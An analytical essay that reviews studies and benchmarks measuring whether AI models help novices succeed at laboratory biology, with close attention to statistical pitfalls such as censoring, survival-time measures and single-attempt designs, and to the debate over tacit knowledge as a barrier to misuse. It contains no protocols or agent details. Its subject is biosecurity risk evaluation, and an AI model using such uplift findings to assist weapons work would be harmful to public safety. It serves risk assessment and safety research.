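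The analysis assumes that models improve the odds by the same factor at every step, which looks doubtful for cloning. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. More of the people with models made one acceptable product (29% against 24%), but they did slightly worse on the full task. Averaging over all the steps makes it hard to tell whether a model helps people finish the task or only helps them start.

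The difference matters for misuse. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible if they have more time. But if everyone gets stuck on the same late step and the model can't diagnose the problem, reaching that step sooner won't help them much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports from the chat transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

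### Attempts needed to succeed

The paper's most direct evidence on learning through failure is a table headed "Median Number of Attempts to Succeed per Task". For pipetting, the median was eight attempts without models and five with them. For cell culture, it was four without and three with. For the other three tasks, it was two in both groups.

The heading implies that the table covers only people who succeeded. The paper doesn't say so, but its other figures make it likely. More than 80% of participants never succeeded at cloning, so how many attempts the typical person would need is unknown, and the paper accordingly gives no median time for that task. It could give a median number of attempts only by leaving out the people who failed, or by counting their unsuccessful attempts as though they had ended in success.

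Leaving out people who don't succeed in the time available biases the comparison. Suppose each group has ten people and there is time for six attempts. Without a model, one person needs 3 attempts, the next needs 4, and so on up to 12. With a model, each person needs two fewer, so the range is 1 to 10. Among those who succeed within six attempts, the average is 4.5 attempts without a model and 3.5 with one, so the measured difference is one attempt instead of two.

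| | Without model | With model | Apparent or true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who succeed within six attempts | 4 | 6 | |
| Median attempts among those who succeed | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Median attempts everyone would need | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

The model saves everyone two attempts, but the researcher sees a saving of only one because the model has helped two slower learners succeed in time, and their higher counts raise the model group's median. Something similar may have happened in cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, in which case the true saving could be larger than one attempt. The measured saving could also be too large, for instance if a model's bad advice made struggling learners give up and left only the quick ones in the count.

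This problem should affect pipetting least, because about four fifths of each group succeeded. Pipetting was also the first task, so nobody had yet spent weeks on other work. The drop from eight attempts to five is therefore the better evidence that models reduced the number of failures. It is weaker evidence about long projects, because a pipetting attempt takes little time and gives a numerical result.

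The tie on the other tasks is extremely weak evidence. If the table covers only successes, the medians for RNA measurement come from five people in one group and eight in the other.

It's also not clear what counted as an attempt. The researchers scored submitted samples, so an attempt was probably a submission. A learner who noticed a problem and started again without submitting anything would then not have added to the count. For cell culture, success required three acceptable samples in a row, and the learning curve looks very different depending on how those were counted. If each sample counted separately, three was the lowest possible number, and at least half of the successful people with models never had a sample rejected. If the three together counted as one attempt, the typical successful person with a model failed twice first.

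None of this shows whether people with models learned more from each failure. They may have started with a better method and improved at the same rate as everyone else. Separating these explanations would require the success rate on each successive attempt, including attempts by people who never succeeded.

### Censoring and time to success

The trial's time data account better for participants who did not succeed. Many had not yet succeeded at cell culture when the study ended after about 53 days. They would have needed longer, but nobody knows how much longer, so statisticians call their times censored. Leaving these people out, or treating them as if they had all succeeded on the last day, would make learning look too fast.

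Restricted mean survival time (RMST) avoids the problem by asking a narrower question. The researcher picks a cut-off and calculates the average time people spent without having succeeded, up to that point:

RMST = average of min(*T*, *τ*)

Here *T* is the day a person succeeds and *τ* is the cut-off. The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually death. In this trial the event is success, so a shorter time is better.

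Suppose five people have 50 days to complete a task. Three succeed on days 10, 20 and 30, and the other two run out of time. The RMST is (10 + 20 + 30 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 32 days. This is a fair way to compare two groups over the same 50 days, but it doesn't estimate how long the task takes, because the last two people might have needed another year.

The calculation counts someone who drops out on day 20 among those still trying until that day, then excludes them. This assumes that dropouts would have done about as well as those who stayed, which may be too optimistic if people left because they were discouraged.

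In the Active Site trial, the results were as follows:

| Task | Cut-off (days) | RMST without models | RMST with models | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 53 | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.7) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) |
| Virus production | 39 | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.2) |
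| RNA measurement | 23 | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) |

The clearest benefit in the trial is the gain of six calendar days in cell culture, or about four sessions. Hong and colleagues describe this as reaching success about six days earlier, which is slightly misleading because the figure combines faster success with more frequent success. Ignoring dropouts, the averages imply that successful people took about 28 days without models and 24 with them. Because this difference applies only to people who succeeded, it accounts for less than half of the six days. The rest comes from the model arm having fewer people who never succeeded, each of whom is counted as taking the full 53 days.

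Half of the model arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45, so the medians differ by two weeks. The six-day figure is more reliable, because only 55% of the control arm ever succeeded. The control arm's median therefore falls near the end of the trial, where one or two more or fewer successes would have moved it a lot.

For pipetting, the median time fell from about three days to two, and a test comparing the two groups' successes over the whole trial was significant (*P* = 0.016), but the RMST difference was not. Most of the RMST comes from the roughly one-fifth of participants who never met the standard and were each counted as taking 53 days, so a one-day gain for the typical participant barely changes it. Some of those who never met the standard may have stopped trying, because the researchers allowed people to move on after meeting a lower standard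 or after ten days.

Restricted mean survival time (RMST) could hardly have detected a difference between the groups on the harder tasks. Over 90% of each group never succeeded at the full core sequence, so the average time to success, capped at 53 days, was about 52 days in both groups.

Time to success is also only a rough measure of effort, because people worked on several tasks in parallel. Someone who concentrated on cell culture would finish it sooner but make less progress on cloning. Control participants were still succeeding at cell culture in about the final week, so the trial can't show whether the two groups would eventually have reached the same level. For someone who kept working for six months, the model might only save some time, or it might help a good deal more.

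### How participants used the models

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that participants who used models more did better, as one might expect if models help people learn from failure. Participants with models sent an average of 23 messages a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). For each standard deviation of additional use, the odds of succeeding at cell culture were 1.39 times as high (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

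The researchers say this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to more success. I think that is too strong. The interval for heavier use includes a doubling of the odds, and nobody assigned people to use the models more or less. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble, which could hide a real benefit from each question.

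Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had the models became less confident that the models were helping, while participants without them became more confident that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the work doesn't seem to have been harder for either group. Learners judge their own progress poorly, so the drop in confidence among those with the models is weak evidence about how much the models helped. But it suggests that daily use exposed limits that a one-hour study might not reveal.

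Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because videos show things that are hard to convey in text, such as how someone holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because participants split their votes for AI between several of them. Models could also still have provided help beyond YouTube, which both groups had.

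Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more than others and found none. People who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test did better at cell culture with or without a model, but having a model helped them about as much as it helped others. In the 2025 dental trial of ChatGPT, by contrast, nearly all the benefit went to students with weak spatial ability. The two tests measure different abilities, and Hong and colleagues' trial was only large enough to detect large differences between subgroups.

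The trial's co-author from METR says it might understate what models can do, because many people may need longer to learn to use them well and other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The first reason is hard to reconcile with eight weeks of almost daily use, unless people need teaching as well as practice. The second would apply to almost any trial of a new model.

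### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was far smaller, but it is useful because it reports every participant's result on each attempt. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and the ten participants were employees of the laboratory with no experience of such work. The task took about three days, and each person could try it twice. Five participants had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

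| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The risk ratio was 3 after one attempt and 1.3 after two. We would expect this if a model mainly helps people succeed the first time, while others catch up by repeating the task. But with five people per group, a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if ChatGPT had no effect.

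The second attempt wasn't a clean test of learning either. An expert offered help when people were stuck, which could include writing a better question for ChatGPT, and gave brief guidance before the second attempt. The control arm's recovery may therefore reflect the expert's help. The paper is also inconsistent about how many control participants finished. According to the text, one more finished on the second attempt, which would make two in total, but the total is then given as three. The table of individual results shows two more finishing, which matches the total of three.

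Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people vary widely in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is very hard to measure. They recommend dividing a task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording their mistakes in each. This would have helped in the Active Site trial, where people who failed at cell culture could not try virus production.

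Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest that the number of people in the model group should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so about 100 people if that probability is 1%. They reason that a group this size would reveal help that works only 1% of the time. But if the help works for 1% of people, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and one success would not show that the model was responsible.

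### The UK institute's findings and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported results that are more encouraging for AI assistance but more worrying for security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that novices in AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed.

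This seems to contradict the Active Site trial, but AISI gave no counts, success rates or description of the tasks. It also didn't say how many novices succeeded without a model, so the statement doesn't establish uplift. Hong and colleagues cite AISI's report among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both. The link between use and success has the earlier problem in reverse, because persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning participants to unlimited questions or only a few each day.

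For written work, AISI did report that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus-related experiment, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios look larger than risk ratios when success is common. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the model group had done so, which is 2.7 times the share. Even so, the effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found in laboratory work, which fits the view that models help more with planning than with execution. AISI said it hoped to publish more about its laboratory studies, but its list of posts in late November 2026 included no fuller account.

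No published trial appears to have given novices 2026 models and followed them through weeks of laboratory work. GPT-5, the newest major model in the Active Site trial, was available only for about the last two weeks, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. In their second survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the result of a 2026 repeat with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of the model arm would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, which is remarkably close agreement given how little can be learned from nine successes. In a repeat of the same size, the model arm would need about 13 successes, or 17%, to differ significantly from a control arm with five. If the forecasters are right, another trial of this size would probably find no significant difference either.

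## Transcripts and benchmarks of failure diagnosis

The success rates from the eight-week trial don't show whether people failed because they got bad advice or because they carried out good advice badly. The difference matters for predicting the effect of newer models, because a better model can correct bad advice but may do little for people who lack manual skill.

Researchers can separate these causes in two ways. They can review what participants asked, what the model answered and what the participants did next, or they can leave out the learner and test whether models diagnose problems correctly from experimental records.

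### Recounting the failures in one task

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, took the first approach. They studied molecular cloning, where Hong and colleagues had expected models to help most but found no benefit. The planning step, in which participants chose their materials and a method for combining them, takes no manual skill.

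Of the 77 people with models, 60 began the task by requesting materials, and 12 eventually succeeded. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials. By that count, 44 people requested the correct materials but still failed, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the laboratory notebooks to check what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials, including the four whom Hong and colleagues had already identified. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

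| | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Began the task | 60 | 60 |
| Had a correct plan | 56 | 29 |
| Failed with a wrong plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed despite a correct plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people with a correct plan | 21% | 41% |

In the recount, about two thirds of the people who began the task and failed had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts and conclude that model mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift. But some participants may also have ignored correct advice or left out information the model needed, so the 31 wrong plans are not a count of model errors.

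Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%", and the caution is appropriate because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If none of the other 31 could have done the manual work, giving everyone a correct plan would still have produced only 12 successes. If they were as skilled as the 29, it would have produced about 25. The real number is probably in between. With only 29 people, the 41% also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59% from chance alone.

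Using the last attempt can also bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who followed a correct plan, failed by hand and then switched to a wrong plan counts as a planning failure, which makes the hands-on success rate look too high. Someone who found the correct plan in the final week and then failed counts as a hands-on failure, even if they had time for only one try, which makes the rate look too low. So 41% is probably too high an estimate of how well the whole group could have done the manual work at that point, but novices given good advice from the first day might exceed it.

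Even under the optimistic assumption, the effect would be moderate. If 25 of the 77 people with models had succeeded, their success rate would have been 32%, compared with the control arm's actual 18%. The risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85.

These counts cover only the participants who had models. To find out whether the models made planning worse or just failed to improve it, researchers would need to do the same recount for the control arm. The original comparison is of little help because it counted a request as correct even when it included wrong materials.

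The 31 wrong plans came from people's *last* attempts, which may be the most important detail for learning through failure. These participants had weeks to fail, ask for help and try again, but still had a wrong plan when they gave up or ran out of time. A learner who wrongly believes the plan is sound may respond to each failure by practising the manual work, which can't fix the plan.

Wrong plans can also make a learning curve misleading. Suppose half of a group has a correct plan and a 20% chance of success on each attempt, while the other half has a wrong plan and no chance. About 37% of the group will have succeeded after six attempts and 49% after twenty, after which the curve will barely rise. A researcher who looked only at the success rates might conclude that half the group lacked manual ability.

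A future trial could measure the two causes directly by giving a randomly chosen half of each arm a correct plan for a harmless task. If those participants did much better than the others, planning was the obstacle. If they failed at about the same rate, the obstacle was probably the manual work or diagnosing later problems.

### Old questions and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle low-quality questions much better. The second improvement could matter a great deal to novices, who often don't know which details to mention. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

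Replaying old questions can't confirm that prediction, though it is reasonable. Once a newer model gives a different answer, the rest of the old conversation no longer applies. A participant who received a correct plan in the first week would have started the manual work sooner and run into other problems, and might have asked questions nobody asked in 2025. A replay can't show whether the model would have solved those problems or whether the participant would have followed its advice.

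The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers test the second model only on questions the first got wrong, it will still score 70%, which looks like a huge improvement on zero. Rodriguez and colleagues had better reasons for choosing the planning step, including that it matters to the rest of the task and its outcome is easy to check. But models are also likely to improve quickly on steps whose answers are easy to check, so progress there is weaker evidence that they have improved at judging a blurry photograph or working out which of several small slips ruined a week's work.

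A new learner would also behave differently from the 2025 participants. Someone used to more capable chatbots might upload more photographs and ask better questions, or check the answers less carefully. Only a new trial can measure the combined effect of these changes.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people thought the trial's result confirmed that tacit knowledge is a barrier, while others thought the models were simply not good enough yet. The recount gives some support to the second view, since choosing a plan didn't require any feel for the work. But 17 people failed despite having a correct plan, and they might have lacked tacit knowledge.

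Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. Writing for SecureBio with four colleagues, they object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from routine hand skills to the judgement of a leading expert. They arrange these skills by how long they take to learn:

- basic manual techniques: days with supervision, or weeks without
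- carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time: weeks to months
- recognising common failures whose fixes someone has written down: weeks to months
- adapting a procedure to local conditions: months to years
- diagnosing failures that nobody has documented: years

Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the more basic skills, so the difficulty of becoming an expert offers little reassurance. They add that basic training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate some mistakes.

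They also point out how many people learn laboratory work. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. But most of them had teachers, classmates and a working laboratory, so the numbers are weak evidence about someone learning alone. The amateurs Jia and colleagues mention are a closer comparison, but people rarely publicise failed home experiments.

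Scholars who study past weapons programmes draw nearly the opposite lesson. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argue that skill depends on people, teams and places as well as written instructions. Experienced colleagues notice each other's mistakes, a team divides the work among people with different skills, and staff learn how their equipment behaves. When people move to another site, some of that knowledge may be lost or no longer apply.

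Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also emphasises management and secrecy. A programme that hides its work may have to keep its specialists apart, so they can't easily learn from each other's failures. She examines large state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and scientifically trained members but tried and failed to make biological weapons. On this view, giving one person better instructions removes only part of the difficulty.

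There are only a few such cases, and poor leadership or bad luck may explain some of the failures. State programmes also often aimed for reliable large-scale production, which is harder than succeeding once, so their difficulties don't show that a less ambitious project would need the same organisation. These books also can't show whether a chatbot can replace some of the help that people used to get from colleagues.

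The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. Jia and colleagues' argument is fairly persuasive if harm requires only well-documented steps, but the historical evidence is more relevant if someone must adapt the work, combine many steps and solve unfamiliar problems. Either way, the learning times Jia and colleagues give are the judgement of experienced scientists, not measurements from a trial.

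The eight-week trial is only a rough test of those estimates. Participants had 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks. Around four fifths of them learned pipetting, but fewer than a fifth succeeded at each of the three hardest tasks. These results are compatible with learning times of "weeks to months", but they don't show that the others would have succeeded with more time. The trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and separate tasks, which removed many of the difficulties with teams and places that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider important. Even a high success rate would therefore not have refuted their view.

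### Question-and-answer tests

In 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well models answer practical troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists that year on questions in the experts' own specialties, which made novice uplift seem much more plausible. METR cites this result as background to the eight-week trial.

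Newer models score well above that level. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for the model, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so guessing tricks probably don't explain much of its score. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer, and they come from a version of the model with some safeguards turned off. They measure what the model knows rather than how much it could help an ordinary user.

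The scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is on individual statements. Each question contains several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 62%. The experts' lower score therefore doesn't mean that they are wrong about most things in their own field.

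In a VCT question, an expert has also already described the problem for the model, and a novice may not be able to describe it as well. Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*). The VCT supports the claim that models can answer difficult troubleshooting questions, but it can't show how often a novice would ask them well enough to get the right answer.

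### Tests using experimental records

Some newer tests give models the kind of messy evidence found in everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work, including failed experiments and conflicting observations.

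DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI prepared the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. GPT-6 Astra, using a setting that allows extra reasoning, earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory. The model was still weak at reading images, checking experimental controls and applying the context of an experiment.

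Those weaknesses matter most to novices, who can't easily tell when a model has misread a photograph. An average score also doesn't distinguish small omissions from mistakes that would ruin the next attempt.

*Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from the laboratory software company Benchling, tests models on changes that scientists made by trial and error to get published procedures working in their own laboratories. Experts reviewed the changes, and Benchling turned them into tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%. The tasks call for advice close to what a learner needs after a failure, but the scientists had probably already ruled out many of the mistakes a beginner would make.

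### Choosing the next step

A useful adviser has to interpret a failed attempt and decide what the learner should do differently. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) compared these abilities using 20 decisions from real research in drug discovery and genomics. Their employer, Gamow Labs, gave five AI agents the records that existed when each decision was made, but withheld the laboratory's decision. Each agent had to commit to a next step, and graders checked its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

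GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. Across all five, performance depended on what a criterion required:

| Type of criterion | Average pass rate | Share that no agent passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
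| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. If the same weakness affects advice to learners, a model might explain a failed result fairly well and still recommend a poor next attempt. A learner who tested only the model's explanations would then trust its recommendations too much.

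However, the low scores don't mean models are useless at choosing. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowered scores by design. They also based the criteria on one laboratory's decision, although another sensible researcher might have chosen differently. Scores from biologists who hadn't seen the answer would help show how much of the difficulty is specific to AI. Gamow Labs sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the gap.

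A follow-up test suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed. Reilly and colleagues took five important decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hint directed GPT-6 Astra to evidence or a consideration without stating the answer. The model then made the right decision in all five cases, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%. They ran each task only once with the hint, but luck is unlikely to explain all five changes, since none of the five agents had made any of these decisions correctly without it.

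The people who wrote the hints knew the answer. An experienced scientist might give a similar hint during ordinary work, perhaps by asking whether the model had considered the whole result, but a novice often wouldn't know what to point out. The same model could therefore help an expert more than a beginner, even though the beginner has more to learn. This would fit the finding that the 2025 models handled poor questions badly, although newer models may need less guidance.

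### Models that see the results of their advice

LabBench agents gave one answer and never saw the result. The AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) test let models choose a series of real experiments, and machines ran each one and returned the result. DeepTech reports that the physical tests involved seven models and 4,079 experiments. Many of the tasks were harmless exercises, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour, usually with 12 rounds to succeed. Machines did the manual work, so a learner's clumsiness could not affect the results.

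Models did much better in simulation than with real equipment. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 on simulated optimisation tasks but only 16.5 on the physical ones. On the hardest colour-matching task, none of 54 physical runs met the strict standard. Real measurements vary, so a model, like a learner after a failed attempt, has to decide whether a disappointing result means its plan was wrong or was partly noise.

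In some runs, the researchers also made the equipment start dispensing the wrong amounts without telling the model. The models got back to the target in 12 of these 20 runs. Gemini had the best optimisation score but recovered in none of its three. Three runs are too few to judge a model, since one that recovered half the time would fail all three about 12% of the time.

In one run, Claude repeated an earlier mixture, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. In another run, Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but dismissed it as instability or noise, and never recovered. If each attempt took a learner three days, a correct diagnosis that didn't change the advice until the twelfth round would help only after more than a month.

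## What single-session uplift evaluations measure and miss

Unlike benchmarks of failure diagnosis, uplift studies include a learner, but many last only a few hours or days, and many ask people to write a plan without carrying it out. Developers such as Anthropic use studies like these to judge how risky a new model is, so it matters whether the results are likely to overestimate or underestimate uplift.

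### Two early studies of written plans

Two well-known early studies date from 2024. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable, but later studies have kept much of their design.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a planning exercise at RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts scored the feasibility of each plan on a 9-point scale.

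Teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and teams without them 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (*p* = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the individual scores is about −1.2 to 0.8, so the study couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Safeguards also affected the result, because one of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions and its users went back to search engines.

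The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with chatbots. Two knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last out of 15. The third was highly experienced with chatbots and had the best plan, but the researchers credit the biological part of that plan mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. When teams differ this much, comparing eight of them with four can reveal only a very large effect.

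OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger but much shorter study. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students each completed five written tasks in one supervised session of up to five hours. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions, while the students' version had its normal safeguards, so the study can't show whether experts gain more than students from the same model.

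Neither difference was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it acknowledged that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. OpenAI noted that standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could be much worse. Walsh also thought that both teams' conclusions went too far, because neither had tested whether anyone could create a threat.

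### Longer written tasks

Newer models have produced much larger effects on written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes 57 novices who worked on eight sets of difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, the novices were right about 17% of the time with models and 5% of the time with only the internet, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

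Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far. With models, their scores rose over time on most of the question sets, while scores without models barely changed, so a shorter study would have found less uplift. Participants improved by searching and thinking for longer rather than by learning from failure, since nobody told them whether their answers were right.

The task with the 13-hour limit was an exception. People with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that models had less to add because everyone had received the key scientific paper. Only about 15 people did this task, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

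Many of the models came from the same generation as those in the eight-week laboratory trial, where the estimated risk ratio for a similar new task was only 1.42. The gap between the two results is a good reason not to use one to predict the other, but it doesn't measure how much uplift is lost between written tasks and laboratory work, because the people and tasks were different.

### Expert trials in system cards

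Anthropic describes one trial in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours over three days to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than an internet-only group, which had just six people.

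Even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so every participant's plan would have failed on the first attempt. The improvement therefore matters only to someone who can try again. If each failed attempt let a person find and fix exactly one mistake, the average Mythos Preview user would need about five attempts and the average Opus 4.6 user about eight. But if each plan contained one mistake that its writer could never find, neither group would succeed. A written trial can't distinguish between these cases.

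Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. That is probably true, but the trial didn't measure how hard. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey base this partly on the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His success shows that people can sometimes overcome the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed.

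Later trials were smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, includes a trial that compared seven chemists who had the model with three who didn't. In a separate exercise, six biologists each worked on a harmless plant-disease problem with an expert in using language models. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The time saved depends on that estimate, because no pair worked without the model.

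Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outscored all three pairs with a specialist, and Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of pair were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would still occur a fifth of the time. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists scored slightly higher. Neither result is strong evidence about how much specialist knowledge the model can replace.

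Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. With so few raters, one person can change the apparent result.

### Short studies and studies without physical attempts

People often treat "it was only one session" and "nobody did anything physical" as the same criticism, but a study can have either limitation without the other:

| | Written work only | Physical attempts |
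| --- | --- | --- |
| One session | OpenAI's 2024 study | The brain-surgery simulator trials; the robot guide dog trial |
| Several days or weeks | Mouton and colleagues; the protocol trial by Anthropic | The Los Alamos pilot; the eight-week laboratory trial |

The RAND teams had seven weeks, but each submitted only one plan, which experts scored at the end. No team tried out its plan, so none saw it fail and had to work out why. The surgical students, by contrast, made at least six physical attempts in a single visit.

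The main weakness of the OpenAI study is that it didn't test whether participants could carry out their answers. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the typical participant needed about three hours. A ten-hour session might have produced better answers, but it wouldn't have fixed this weakness.

### How the first attempt can mislead

A physical trial can also mislead if each participant makes only one attempt. Suppose novices without a model have a 10% chance of success on each attempt. One AI model gives no help at first but diagnoses failures well, so its users start at 10% and gain five percentage points after each failure. Another gives better initial instructions but can't diagnose failures, so its users have a 15% chance on every attempt.

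| Attempts allowed | Success without a model | Success with the good diagnostician | Success with the better instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| 3 | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% | 56% |
| 10 | 65% | 98% | 80% |

The model that is good at diagnosing failures appears useless after one attempt, but after five, 68% of its users have succeeded, compared with 41% of people without a model (a risk ratio of 1.66). The model with better instructions has a risk ratio of 1.5 after one attempt but only 1.23 after ten, because people without a model have had time to catch up. In a study with one attempt, the second model would appear more dangerous, but anyone able to try more than three times would do better with the first.

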